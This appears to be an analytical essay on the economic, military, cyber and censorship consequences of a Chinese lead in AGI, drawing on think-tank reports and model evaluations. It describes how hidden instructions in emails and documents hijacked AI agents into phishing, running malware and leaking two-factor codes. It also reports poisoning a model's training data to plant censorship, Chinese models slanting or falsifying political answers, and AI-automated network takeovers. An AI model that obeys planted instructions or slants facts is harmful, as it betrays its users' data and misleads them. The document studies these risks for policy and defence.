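A country can fall far behind China and still get richer. Suppose a trading country starts with a tenth of China's output, and its output then doubles while China's grows fortyfold. It would then produce one two-hundredth as much as China, but if its population had not changed, its people would be twice as rich on average.

Whether it doubled its output would depend partly on who got the gains from trade. Davidson expects that if several AI companies competed to sell to German manufacturers, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains. A single seller could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. The Chinese government could give its AI exporters the same power by merging them or setting their prices. Customers that already relied on Chinese suppliers would find it hardest to switch.

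The effect on a country would also depend on what it had to sell. If AGI could do any job as well as a person, as Sytsma assumes, people would earn money from what they owned and very little from their work. Countries that rely on exporting clothes, electronics or office services made with cheap labour would lose their main advantage. Countries with minerals, energy or farmland could still sell what a fast-growing Chinese economy needed, perhaps at higher prices. Many of the states allied to neither power belong to one of these two groups, so some could end up much better off than others.

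Poorer countries might also fall behind in using AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that AI use rises strongly with national income. Singapore used Anthropic's models 4.6 times as much as expected for its population. The report warns that if countries that use more AI also gain more productivity from it, AI could reverse the recent trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. This risk would also exist under an American lead.

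Other countries' bargaining power would probably suffer more than their income. In a trade dispute, each side's strength depends on how much it would lose if the trade stopped. Suppose trade with a particular country is worth 1 percent of China's income today. If that trade doubles while China's economy grows fortyfold, it is worth 0.05 percent. China could end it with little loss, while the other country might lose its source of AI, machinery and medicines. China could then ask for lower prices, access to ports or political concessions without needing to make an explicit threat. Greater wealth would also pay for a larger military, which could add to the pressure.

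A few US allies and partners would be in a stronger position until China learned to make what they supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and Japan produces about 90 percent of certain materials that chip factories need. CFR expects the United States and China to depend on such suppliers for years, and argues that no country can win economically from AI on its own. AGI might help a leader replace these suppliers sooner.

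The United States could more easily refuse China's terms because it has its own AI industry and a very large economy. Its allies could share that strength as long as they and the United States traded as one bloc producing more than half of world output. Countries allied with neither power would have to join that bloc, accept China's terms, or bargain with both sides while each still wanted their business.

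## Military and cyber pressure on other countries

A lead in AGI could give China more military power long before it changed the world economy, because Chinese forces could use a better model to plan operations, pick targets and break into other countries' computers as soon as they had it. Whether China could then dominate other countries depends mostly on nuclear weapons. A country that can still destroy Chinese cities after a Chinese attack is very hard to conquer or blackmail, however good China's AI is. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and US allies without them rely on extended deterrence, the US commitment to defend them with its own.

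### From a better model to a stronger military

Militaries benefit soonest from AI in planning and intelligence, where staff officers sort reports, rank targets, track supplies and assess damage, and can wait a minute for an answer. According to *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI (Remler, 2026), US forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models to help with targeting in Iran in 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some units have begun using them for intelligence work. Anthropic says the PLA has also used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

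AI is hard to put inside a weapon. Remler points out that a large model needs more power than a small aircraft can carry, that a distant data centre can't reply quickly enough to guide a fast missile, and that current systems work poorly when they are jammed or their sensors are damaged. Developers can avoid some of these problems by training smaller models for narrow tasks. Unlike remotely piloted drones, self-flying drones can keep going when their radio link is jammed, and an army can launch far more of them than it has pilots. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a country with AGI sending out millions of these drones, each flying as well as the best fighter aces.

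Better surveillance would help drones and missiles find targets. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already produce more data than human analysts can read. AI can combine these sources and pick out a ship or a truck in time to strike it.

AGI could also speed up weapons research, but the new weapons would still have to be built. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a new weapon requires thousands of small decisions about factories, training and tactics, made by people with different interests. He therefore suggests that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry far more efficient.

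If that is right, it favours China, which has a huge manufacturing base. It also limits Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new AI capability within weeks. The claim is believable for software, such as a better program for steering drones the army already owns, but much less so for a new class of missile or a thousand new satellites.

### Dominance below and above the nuclear level

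*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals' conventional forces or wreck their infrastructure, but nuclear-armed rivals could still retaliate. Examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure and a new generation of drones. With a "strategic monopoly", a state could also defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile missile, or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. That state could then decide what happened to everyone else, which is close to what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage.

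Disarming a nuclear power is much harder than gaining conventional superiority because it requires near-total success. A country whose drone fleet won nine battles out of ten would be the strongest conventional power in the world. But if it attacked a nuclear-armed enemy and destroyed nine out of ten of its weapons, the enemy could still use the rest to destroy the attacker's largest cities.

The best-known argument that AI would bring both kinds of dominance is in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. His historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

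Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, each year of lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The comparison works best for countries without nuclear weapons, since Iraq had none. Even for them it is limited, because the coalition had already built and trained with the equipment that gave it its lead, whereas a country two years ahead in AI might have mostly designs. Winning battles is also easier than controlling a country afterwards. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States had an enormous technological advantage over North Vietnam and the Taliban but lost both wars.

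### What China would need to disarm the United States

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. Lalwani lists three ways an attacker could remove that ability: destroy all of the victim's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launches. Most writers on the subject imagine the United States doing this to China or Russia. If China led in AGI, it would have to do this to the United States, which is harder in some ways.

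**Submarines.** Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines, but modern submarines are quieter than the sea. They are so hard to detect that some have collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But American submarines can disappear from either coast into tens of millions of square miles of ocean. During the Cold War the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for a time, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. China would not have that geographic advantage. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, because each may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

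**Mobile launchers, silos and bombers.** China and Russia carry some of their missiles on trucks, which can be hidden under bridges and in tunnels. AI seems well suited to finding these trucks in satellite images, though netting and cheap decoys would make that harder. The United States has no such trucks, so finding them more easily would threaten China's deterrent more than America's. American land-based missiles sit in silos at locations China knows, but a strike would have to destroy hundreds of them before the United States launched them. China has only hundreds of missiles, so it would probably need a large and visible build-up before attempting this. American bombers could avoid a strike by staying in the air.

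**Command systems.** AI-assisted hacking could delay an order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the most likely way for AI to interfere with retaliation, and the hardest to assess. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites and flying command posts. Elsewhere, some bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

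**Missile defence.** A defender has less than 30 minutes to track missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop weapons delivered by other means. Fearon points out that a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or send them into ports on underwater drones, and Russia is already developing a nuclear torpedo that can cross an ocean.

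China's leaders would also have to know beforehand that all of this would work. If they had to destroy 100 targets and each attack had an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 37 percent. Raising that to 99 percent would require each attack to be 99.99 percent reliable. Missile defence would ease the requirement but not remove it. If ten warheads survived and the defence had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be about 35 percent.

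In practice nobody could know these probabilities, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole nuclear force. Hackers can't fully test their tools on the real command network either, since the test might look like the start of a war. Several parts of the attack might also fail for the same reason, such as a wrong assumption about how American submarines behave. Fearon doubts that any AGI, however intelligent, could reliably estimate the odds of such an operation, because the necessary data would not exist.

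### How AI could still weaken deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) accepts that a disarming strike is out of reach today but thinks the main obstacle is money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, so the defender cannot keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, even without better robots.

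With costs that low, a country could afford several huge projects at once. Pimpale suggests these could include fleets of radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would weaken a leader's moral reluctance to order it.

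The cost argument has some gaps, however. Pimpale's example requires a hundredfold saving, and a tenfold saving would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold saving looks difficult. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two American rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, the cost of production and parts would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. That is a lot to expect from software alone, though it is possible, since engineering work makes up most of the price of many parts.

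The rival's costs would fall too, because it would have its own AI. If AI halved the cost of a weapon every year, a country six months behind would pay about 40 percent more than the leader for the same weapon. The leader would need to be more than three years ahead to overcome a tenfold cost disadvantage in missile defence. If costs halved every month, a lead of a little over three months would be enough. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on either a very long lead or an intelligence explosion that speeds up manufacturing as well as research.

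Winter-Levy and Lalwani also treat speed as the critical question. Deterrence could fail temporarily if the leading country turned AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals adapted. Rivals would see many new sensors at sea or thousands of interceptors in orbit and have time to respond. They might not notice if China became much better at interpreting data it already collected. But China would have to trust that secret improvement enough to risk retaliation against its own cities. The threatened country would also have cheap responses, such as more decoys and new patrol routes.

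Aschenbrenner suggests that swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Nobody can rule this out, because superintelligence might produce weapons that nobody has thought of. Fearon replies that if we assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can no longer discuss policy sensibly, because no defence would ever be good enough. If AI keeps progressing at anything like today's pace, a lead of about a year would probably leave the American deterrent in place, but a very fast intelligence explosion would make the outcome much less certain.

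Deterrence could also become more dangerous even if it still works. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but argue that a country might take extreme measures if it feared a rival was about to get one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise considers how both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks countries take with their nuclear forces. A fearful government might let junior officers launch missiles, or install a system that fires automatically if its leaders die. Either step would protect the deterrent but make an accidental launch more likely. An accidental war would also harm countries with no part in the rivalry, especially if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate and ruined harvests.

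### Whom the American deterrent protects

Nuclear weapons can let a weaker country win a dispute if it cares more about the outcome. Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Even if a Chinese lead in AGI made America's conventional forces look as weak as North Korea's, the United States could still use its nuclear weapons to protect its own territory.

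The protection is weaker for allies, because the United States cares less about their territory than about its own. A simple model shows how a Chinese lead could make this worse. Let V be the value to the United States of what it is defending, C the cost of a nuclear war, and w the chance that resistance works if no nuclear war breaks out. If backing down counts as zero, resisting is worthwhile only when the risk of nuclear war is below

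wV / (wV + C)

In this made-up example, the United States values its own territory as much as avoiding a nuclear war, and an ally's territory one-twentieth as much.

| | Highest risk worth running if ordinary defence works 80% of the time | Highest risk worth running if it works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **American territory** | 44% | 17% |
| **An ally's territory** | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The model leaves out a great deal, including the losses from a conventional war and the damage to America's reputation if it abandoned an ally. But it shows that better Chinese drones and missiles could weaken an American promise of nuclear protection even if neither country's nuclear arsenal changed. If American forces probably couldn't save the ally anyway, the United States has less reason to risk a nuclear war by trying.

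Partial progress against nuclear weapons also matters more for allies than for the United States. American planners have long tried to limit the damage an enemy could do, partly to make threats on behalf of allies more believable. In the example, halving the damage from a nuclear war would roughly double the risk the United States would run for an ally. Winter-Levy says many academics dismiss this approach because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating, but the US government has generally accepted it. If the government is right, a Chinese lead could hurt allies by making Chinese weapons harder to find, or by convincing Beijing that it could limit the damage to China.

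Among American allies, Britain and France have their own nuclear-armed submarines, but Japan, South Korea and most of Europe rely on the United States for protection. They would not lose that protection immediately, because China could never be sure that the United States would stay out of a conflict. But they might have to give more weight to Chinese demands in disputes too small for the United States to risk a war over.

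Most states allied to neither power have no nuclear protection. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could start more wars against these states, or sponsor wars between them, and usually win. They argue that American nuclear weapons do little to protect countries outside the alliance. The United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear war over its invasion of Ukraine, for example, and they doubt it could make such a threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Vietnam, which disputes territory there with China and has no nuclear-armed ally, could lose islands and fishing grounds to that expansion. A country in South America or Africa would be much safer from invasion, but its distance from China would not protect it from cyberattacks.

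### How a Taiwan crisis could unfold

Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges the United States to defend it, though Washington has long left open the possibility that it would. Suppose China is about a year ahead in AI and has built many more drones and missiles. It orders every ship bound for Taiwan to stop at a Chinese port for inspection. Most shipping companies obey, and Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel, begins to run short.

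Chinese AI tracks American ships and aircraft across the western Pacific closely enough for missiles to hit them. Fearon says that Chinese missiles already make American forces there dangerously vulnerable, and that AI-assisted targeting could help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese hackers also disrupt the ports and communications that the United States needs to send reinforcements, and Beijing denies responsibility.

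The United States could escort ships to Taiwan and risk losing many of its own ships. It could raise its nuclear alert and hope that China backed down, but China probably cares more about Taiwan than the United States does and might take a greater risk. Or the United States could encourage Taiwan to negotiate. Taiwan's government, seeing that help may not come, might accept Chinese control over its foreign policy in return for fuel. China would have gained this control without using a nuclear weapon, and perhaps without firing on anyone.

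An invasion would be harder for China than this sort of pressure. Troops have to cross the strait in ships that the defenders' drones, mines and missiles can detect and hit, so Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers. Mobile launchers and submarines would also make it harder for China to destroy the defenders' missiles at the start. If each side feared that the other had hacked its systems, both might hesitate to begin a complicated operation.

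The pressure might also fail. The United States could send ships through a blockade, leaving China to decide whether to sink them and risk starting a war. Taiwan could prepare by storing fuel and buying large numbers of cheap drones. These preparations take years, so a sudden Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a gradual one. A crisis would also affect distant countries, because they depend on Taiwan's chip factories.

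### Mythos Preview as an example of a sudden jump

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, is some evidence that one company, and so one country, can suddenly gain a new offensive capability. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

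*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute, Britain's state-run AI testing body, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The Institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never completed the takeover.

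The simulated company had no security staff to stop the intruder, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In the first tests, Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment. The stronger version that Anthropic released to its partners later completed it in three of ten attempts.

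Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 major organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level. Some of the rise may reflect more intensive searching, because Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better at judging which ones mattered.

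One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared Mythos Preview to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening swords. Anthropic considers what could have happened if a Chinese laboratory had built the model first. On the earlier trend, other laboratories would have needed about seven months to match it, and Anthropic says China could have used that time to get further into critical American infrastructure. Defenders would also have lost the early warning that Mythos Preview gave them. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Beijing could have kept such flaws secret and collected ways into foreign networks for later use.

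Such a seven-month lead would probably have allowed China more espionage and sabotage, but fallen well short of domination. Other laboratories could have found many of the same flaws, and defenders who noticed an intrusion could have blocked that route. Winter-Levy adds that hacking has rarely forced nuclear-armed countries to give up anything important. Smaller countries are less able to threaten retaliation. If their power companies and hospitals resemble the weakly defended network in the British test, even a temporary Chinese lead could let Beijing punish them.

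### Weaker models and ordinary defences

Attackers can benefit from AI without having the best model. In June 2026, Remler judged that Chinese models could already help with single stages of a cyberattack, though they still needed human guidance for complex, multistep attacks. Anyone can download the open-weight versions, and removing their safeguards costs little. Remler says criminals, terrorists, and hackers from Russia, Iran and North Korea stand to benefit. Other countries could therefore face more attacks even if China never took the lead.

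After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to take basic security measures: install updates promptly, restrict who can access what, and log network activity.

These precautions should help most against attackers with weaker models, who are more likely to rely on flaws that updates already fix. They only partly address a Chinese lead, because a government with a clearly better, secret model could exploit flaws that nobody else had found and no update could fix. Strict access rules and careful monitoring would still limit how far an intruder got.

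The attacker would also be harder to cut off. Remler describes a hacking campaign, probably Chinese, that used Anthropic's model to automate almost all of the work. Anthropic could detect this and close the accounts. If Chinese hackers ran an equally good model on computers in China, no foreign company could see how they used it or switch it off. Governments would have to rely on their own defences, and the countries with the fewest security engineers would take the longest to improve them.

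## Dependence on Chinese AI, and the censorship and surveillance that could come with it

Beijing could also gain influence over countries that buy Chinese AI willingly. If a country runs its hospitals, tax office or power grid on a foreign company's AI, that company's government can cut off access to it. The AI may also come with its makers' political restrictions, and some governments buy Chinese technology to watch their own people. Some of this is already happening with today's models, but some would require far better AI than anyone has.

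### What a supplier's government can do

A country that wants to use AI needs more than a model, and it may buy each of the other parts from abroad too.

| What the country buys | What the supplier's government could do |
|---|---|
| Access to a model on the supplier's servers | End it within hours, raise the price, read the questions or alter the answers |
| A downloaded copy of a model | Withhold later versions |
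| Cloud services and data centres | Shut them down, ration them or copy the data inside |
| AI chips | Stop sales, spare parts and software updates |
| Maintenance and trained staff | Call the engineers home, so that nobody repairs faults |

A government can use these powers without cutting anyone off. It can attach a condition to the next contract, such as silence about Taiwan, and the customer will know that refusing could mean losing access. How much the customer would concede depends largely on how long it would take to replace the system. If an AI system saves a ministry $10 million a month, losing it would cost $10 million if a replacement takes one month and $180 million if it takes 18.

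Remler thinks large organisations would need a long time to switch AI models. A start-up can change models with modest effort, but a ministry has to reformat its data, retrain its staff and redo its safety procedures, and it may have adapted the old model in ways that are hard to repeat with a new one. Remler also suspects that secret contract terms stop some developing countries from dropping one part of a Chinese package. Remler's forecast is based on how organisations usually buy technology, because few governments have relied on any AI long enough to test it.

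The supplier's government could also monitor users. Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and foreigners who use a model hosted in China send their data there. Remler adds that these users can't verify which model is answering them, or whether someone has changed the answer on the way. Some users don't know they are using a Chinese model. After Chinese characters appeared in their code, programmers in Silicon Valley found that two popular American coding tools were running on Zhipu's models. Remler's evidence is more about legal powers and opportunities for surveillance than about known thefts of data.

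### The rare-earth precedent

China has already used this kind of leverage with rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets that go into cars, missiles and wind turbines. China mines around 70 percent of the world's supply and refines around 90 percent. On 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them.

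The licences applied to buyers in every country. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. To get a licence, companies had to tell Chinese officials who would use the magnets and for what, and some complained that this exposed trade secrets.

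Exports recovered over the summer, after the United States and China agreed a truce. On 9 October, China announced wider controls that would have covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met three weeks later. China then suspended the new controls for a year but kept the April licensing requirements, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended restrictions of its own.

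Japan and Europe suffered from a dispute that was mainly between China and the United States. Japan had already had a warning in 2010, when Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months during a quarrel over disputed islands, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Over the next decade, Japan funded an Australian supplier, recycling and substitutes. It cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but its carmakers were still exposed in 2025.

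Losing access to Chinese AI would disrupt customers sooner than losing rare earths, because a carmaker has some magnets in its warehouse, whereas a hosted model stops working as soon as access ends. But China has far less than 90 percent of the world's AI, and most customers could switch to an American model that is at least as good. AI would be much more like rare earths if China had the only AGI.

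### How far open-weight models protect the buyer

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. It can run the model on its own computers, store its data domestically and hire anyone to maintain the system. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights have therefore given up much of the kind of leverage that China gets from supplying rare earths.

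This protection depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models. Anthropic says they seem to be moving toward keeping those models proprietary. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a recent counterexample. According to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. Chinese companies publish weights partly to win users from better-known American rivals, and a company with the best model in the world would have less need to.

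A downloaded model also needs computers to run on. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, has 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy fills about 744 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least six of Nvidia's H200 chips. Many governments could afford that. Serving a whole civil service would take far more chips, and an AGI that did the work of thousands of officials would need more still. A country without its own data centres would have to rent them, and their owner could cut off the country's access even though the model itself was free.

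If Beijing stopped releasing new AI models, a country with a downloaded copy of an old one would lose little at first but more as AI improved. Today, a year-old model can still do most office work. But if an intelligence explosion made year-old models nearly worthless compared with the newest ones, a downloaded copy would give a country hardly any bargaining power.

### Three domains and two routes

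Remler sorts the dangers of Chinese AI by the domain they affect and by how they reach other countries. The three domains are kinetic (physical force), cognitive (what people know and believe) and economic-technological. The dangers reach other countries either because the Chinese state uses AI for its own ends or because Chinese AI spreads abroad, which benefits Beijing even if no official does anything.

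| | The state uses AI | Chinese AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Kinetic** | The army uses AI for planning, weapons and hacking | Hostile states, criminals and terrorists use open-weight models |
| **Cognitive** | Officials censor, watch people and run influence campaigns | Foreign users adopt models that repeat party views or expose their data |
| **Economic-technological** | AI helps Chinese industry become dominant and self-sufficient | Other countries' industries and ministries come to need Chinese suppliers |

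The second column matters most for countries that are not China's military rivals, and nothing in it requires China to have the best AI. Remler therefore wants governments to focus less on how many months behind Chinese models are and more on what they can do.

Remler wrote the framework for American policymakers, and some of the risks it lists as Chinese would follow from any open-weight model. For example, criminals could also download a good American one. The framework also leaves out benefits, so a clinic that gets a useful free model counts only as a new dependency.

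### The agent-hijacking tests

Some of the best-known evidence that Chinese models endanger their users comes from tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering a user's email. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email or document that the agent reads, and the agent may obey it as if the user had written it. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports one of the underlying results, that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor security codes in 37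 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for US models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so a buyer who does the same would have the same weakness.

That result covers only one company's models in 2025, and newer Chinese models can be much better. In July 2026, CAISI ran a similar test on GLM-5.2, hiding instructions for four malicious tasks, such as stealing data, in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, it used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in a trial run. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. That part of the test covered only one task and one hiding place, and the American models had their companies' additional safeguards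 switched on.

American agents can be hijacked too. In a public contest that CAISI described, attackers hijacked each of 13 leading models at least once. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison, because its parent, the Commerce Department, promotes American AI. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

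None of these tests found a deliberate back door. A model that follows hidden instructions will follow them from anyone, including American hackers. Chinese intelligence might still learn of flaws first, because, as Remler points out, a 2021 rule requires Chinese companies to report software flaws to the government before they tell the public. Remler also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned a topic the party considers sensitive. This might be an accidental result of censorship training, but a bank that used the code would be vulnerable whether or not the flaws were deliberate.

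### Political censorship in the models

Chinese regulations from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before public release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the time and BaiChuan about 60 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

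Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription there praises Mao. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just worse in general. But Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove regulation caused the difference.

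In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the English requests when the activity was in China and 24 percent when it was in a foreign democracy. Four American models refused 23 percent of the same requests when the activity was in China and none when it was in a foreign democracy. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the same petition was in a Chinese city.

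The Chinese models refused requests for help organising people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising was in support of the government. This matches research on censorship of Chinese social media, where officials worry more about people gathering than about people complaining. For users elsewhere, it means the restrictions apply mainly to politics in China, so they would affect an exile planning a campaign against the Chinese government much more than a Brazilian planning one against Brazil's.

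When a model refuses to answer, users can at least see that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied nine small open-weight models that can describe pictures. Some answers advanced the official story without refusing. A model might call the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 a military parade, or a detention camp in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent, while these answers rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent.

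The Qwen models also grew and changed design over those generations, so the rise may have more than one cause. The size of the gap between Chinese and other models depended on the judge. The Chinese models gave slanted answers 3.2 times as often as the others when Anthropic's Claude judged them, and 1.6 times as often when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or human experts did.

Running a downloaded copy of a Chinese model on a user's own computers doesn't remove its censorship. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and three American models did not. The censorship was in the model's weights, not only on DeepSeek's website. But six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3 percent of the same prompts. Censorship can therefore disappear when developers train a new model on an old one's answers,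 and an organization with skilled engineers could also retrain R1 to answer the censored prompts.

Censorship is easy to add to a model. Naseh and colleagues put 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model censored its answers to 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a buyer who checked only whether the model did its job well would not have noticed the censorship.

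In most studies, censorship is strongest in Chinese. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found many more Chinese Communist Party talking points in the model's Chinese answers than in its English ones.

| Study and model | What it measured | Chinese | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Share of party talking points in the answers | About 26% | 7% | Very few in Spanish or Arabic |
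| Yang and colleagues, seven Chinese models | Answers that advanced the official story | 18.7% | 7.1% | No data |
| Naseh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | Censored answers to prompts that R1 censors in English | 99.6% | 100% by design | 81% in Korean, 61% in Farsi |

Chinese models are sometimes more biased, or refuse more questions, in other languages than in Chinese. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan's status were more biased in English than in Chinese. It suggests that developers might have tuned the model for foreign audiences, but calls this speculative. By contrast, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found propaganda in only one of DeepSeek R1's 1,200 English answers. The two studies asked different questions, and a question about Taiwan is more likely than most to produce a reply that repeats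 the Chinese government's position. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, but some of those refusals may have occurred only because the model lacked information about the person.

Liu and colleagues found that the form of censorship also changes with language. In Chinese, the models dodged 23 percent of political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would leave out these evasions.

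The evidence does not fully support Remler's claim that party ideology deepens with each new generation of Chinese models. On CAISI's test in Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 matched 9 percent of party talking points, and R1-0528, released four months later, matched 26 percent. But DeepSeek's next major release, V3.1, matched only 12 percent, according to Ticong. Remler also compares these scores with Kimi's, although CAISI warns that it changed the questions between the tests.

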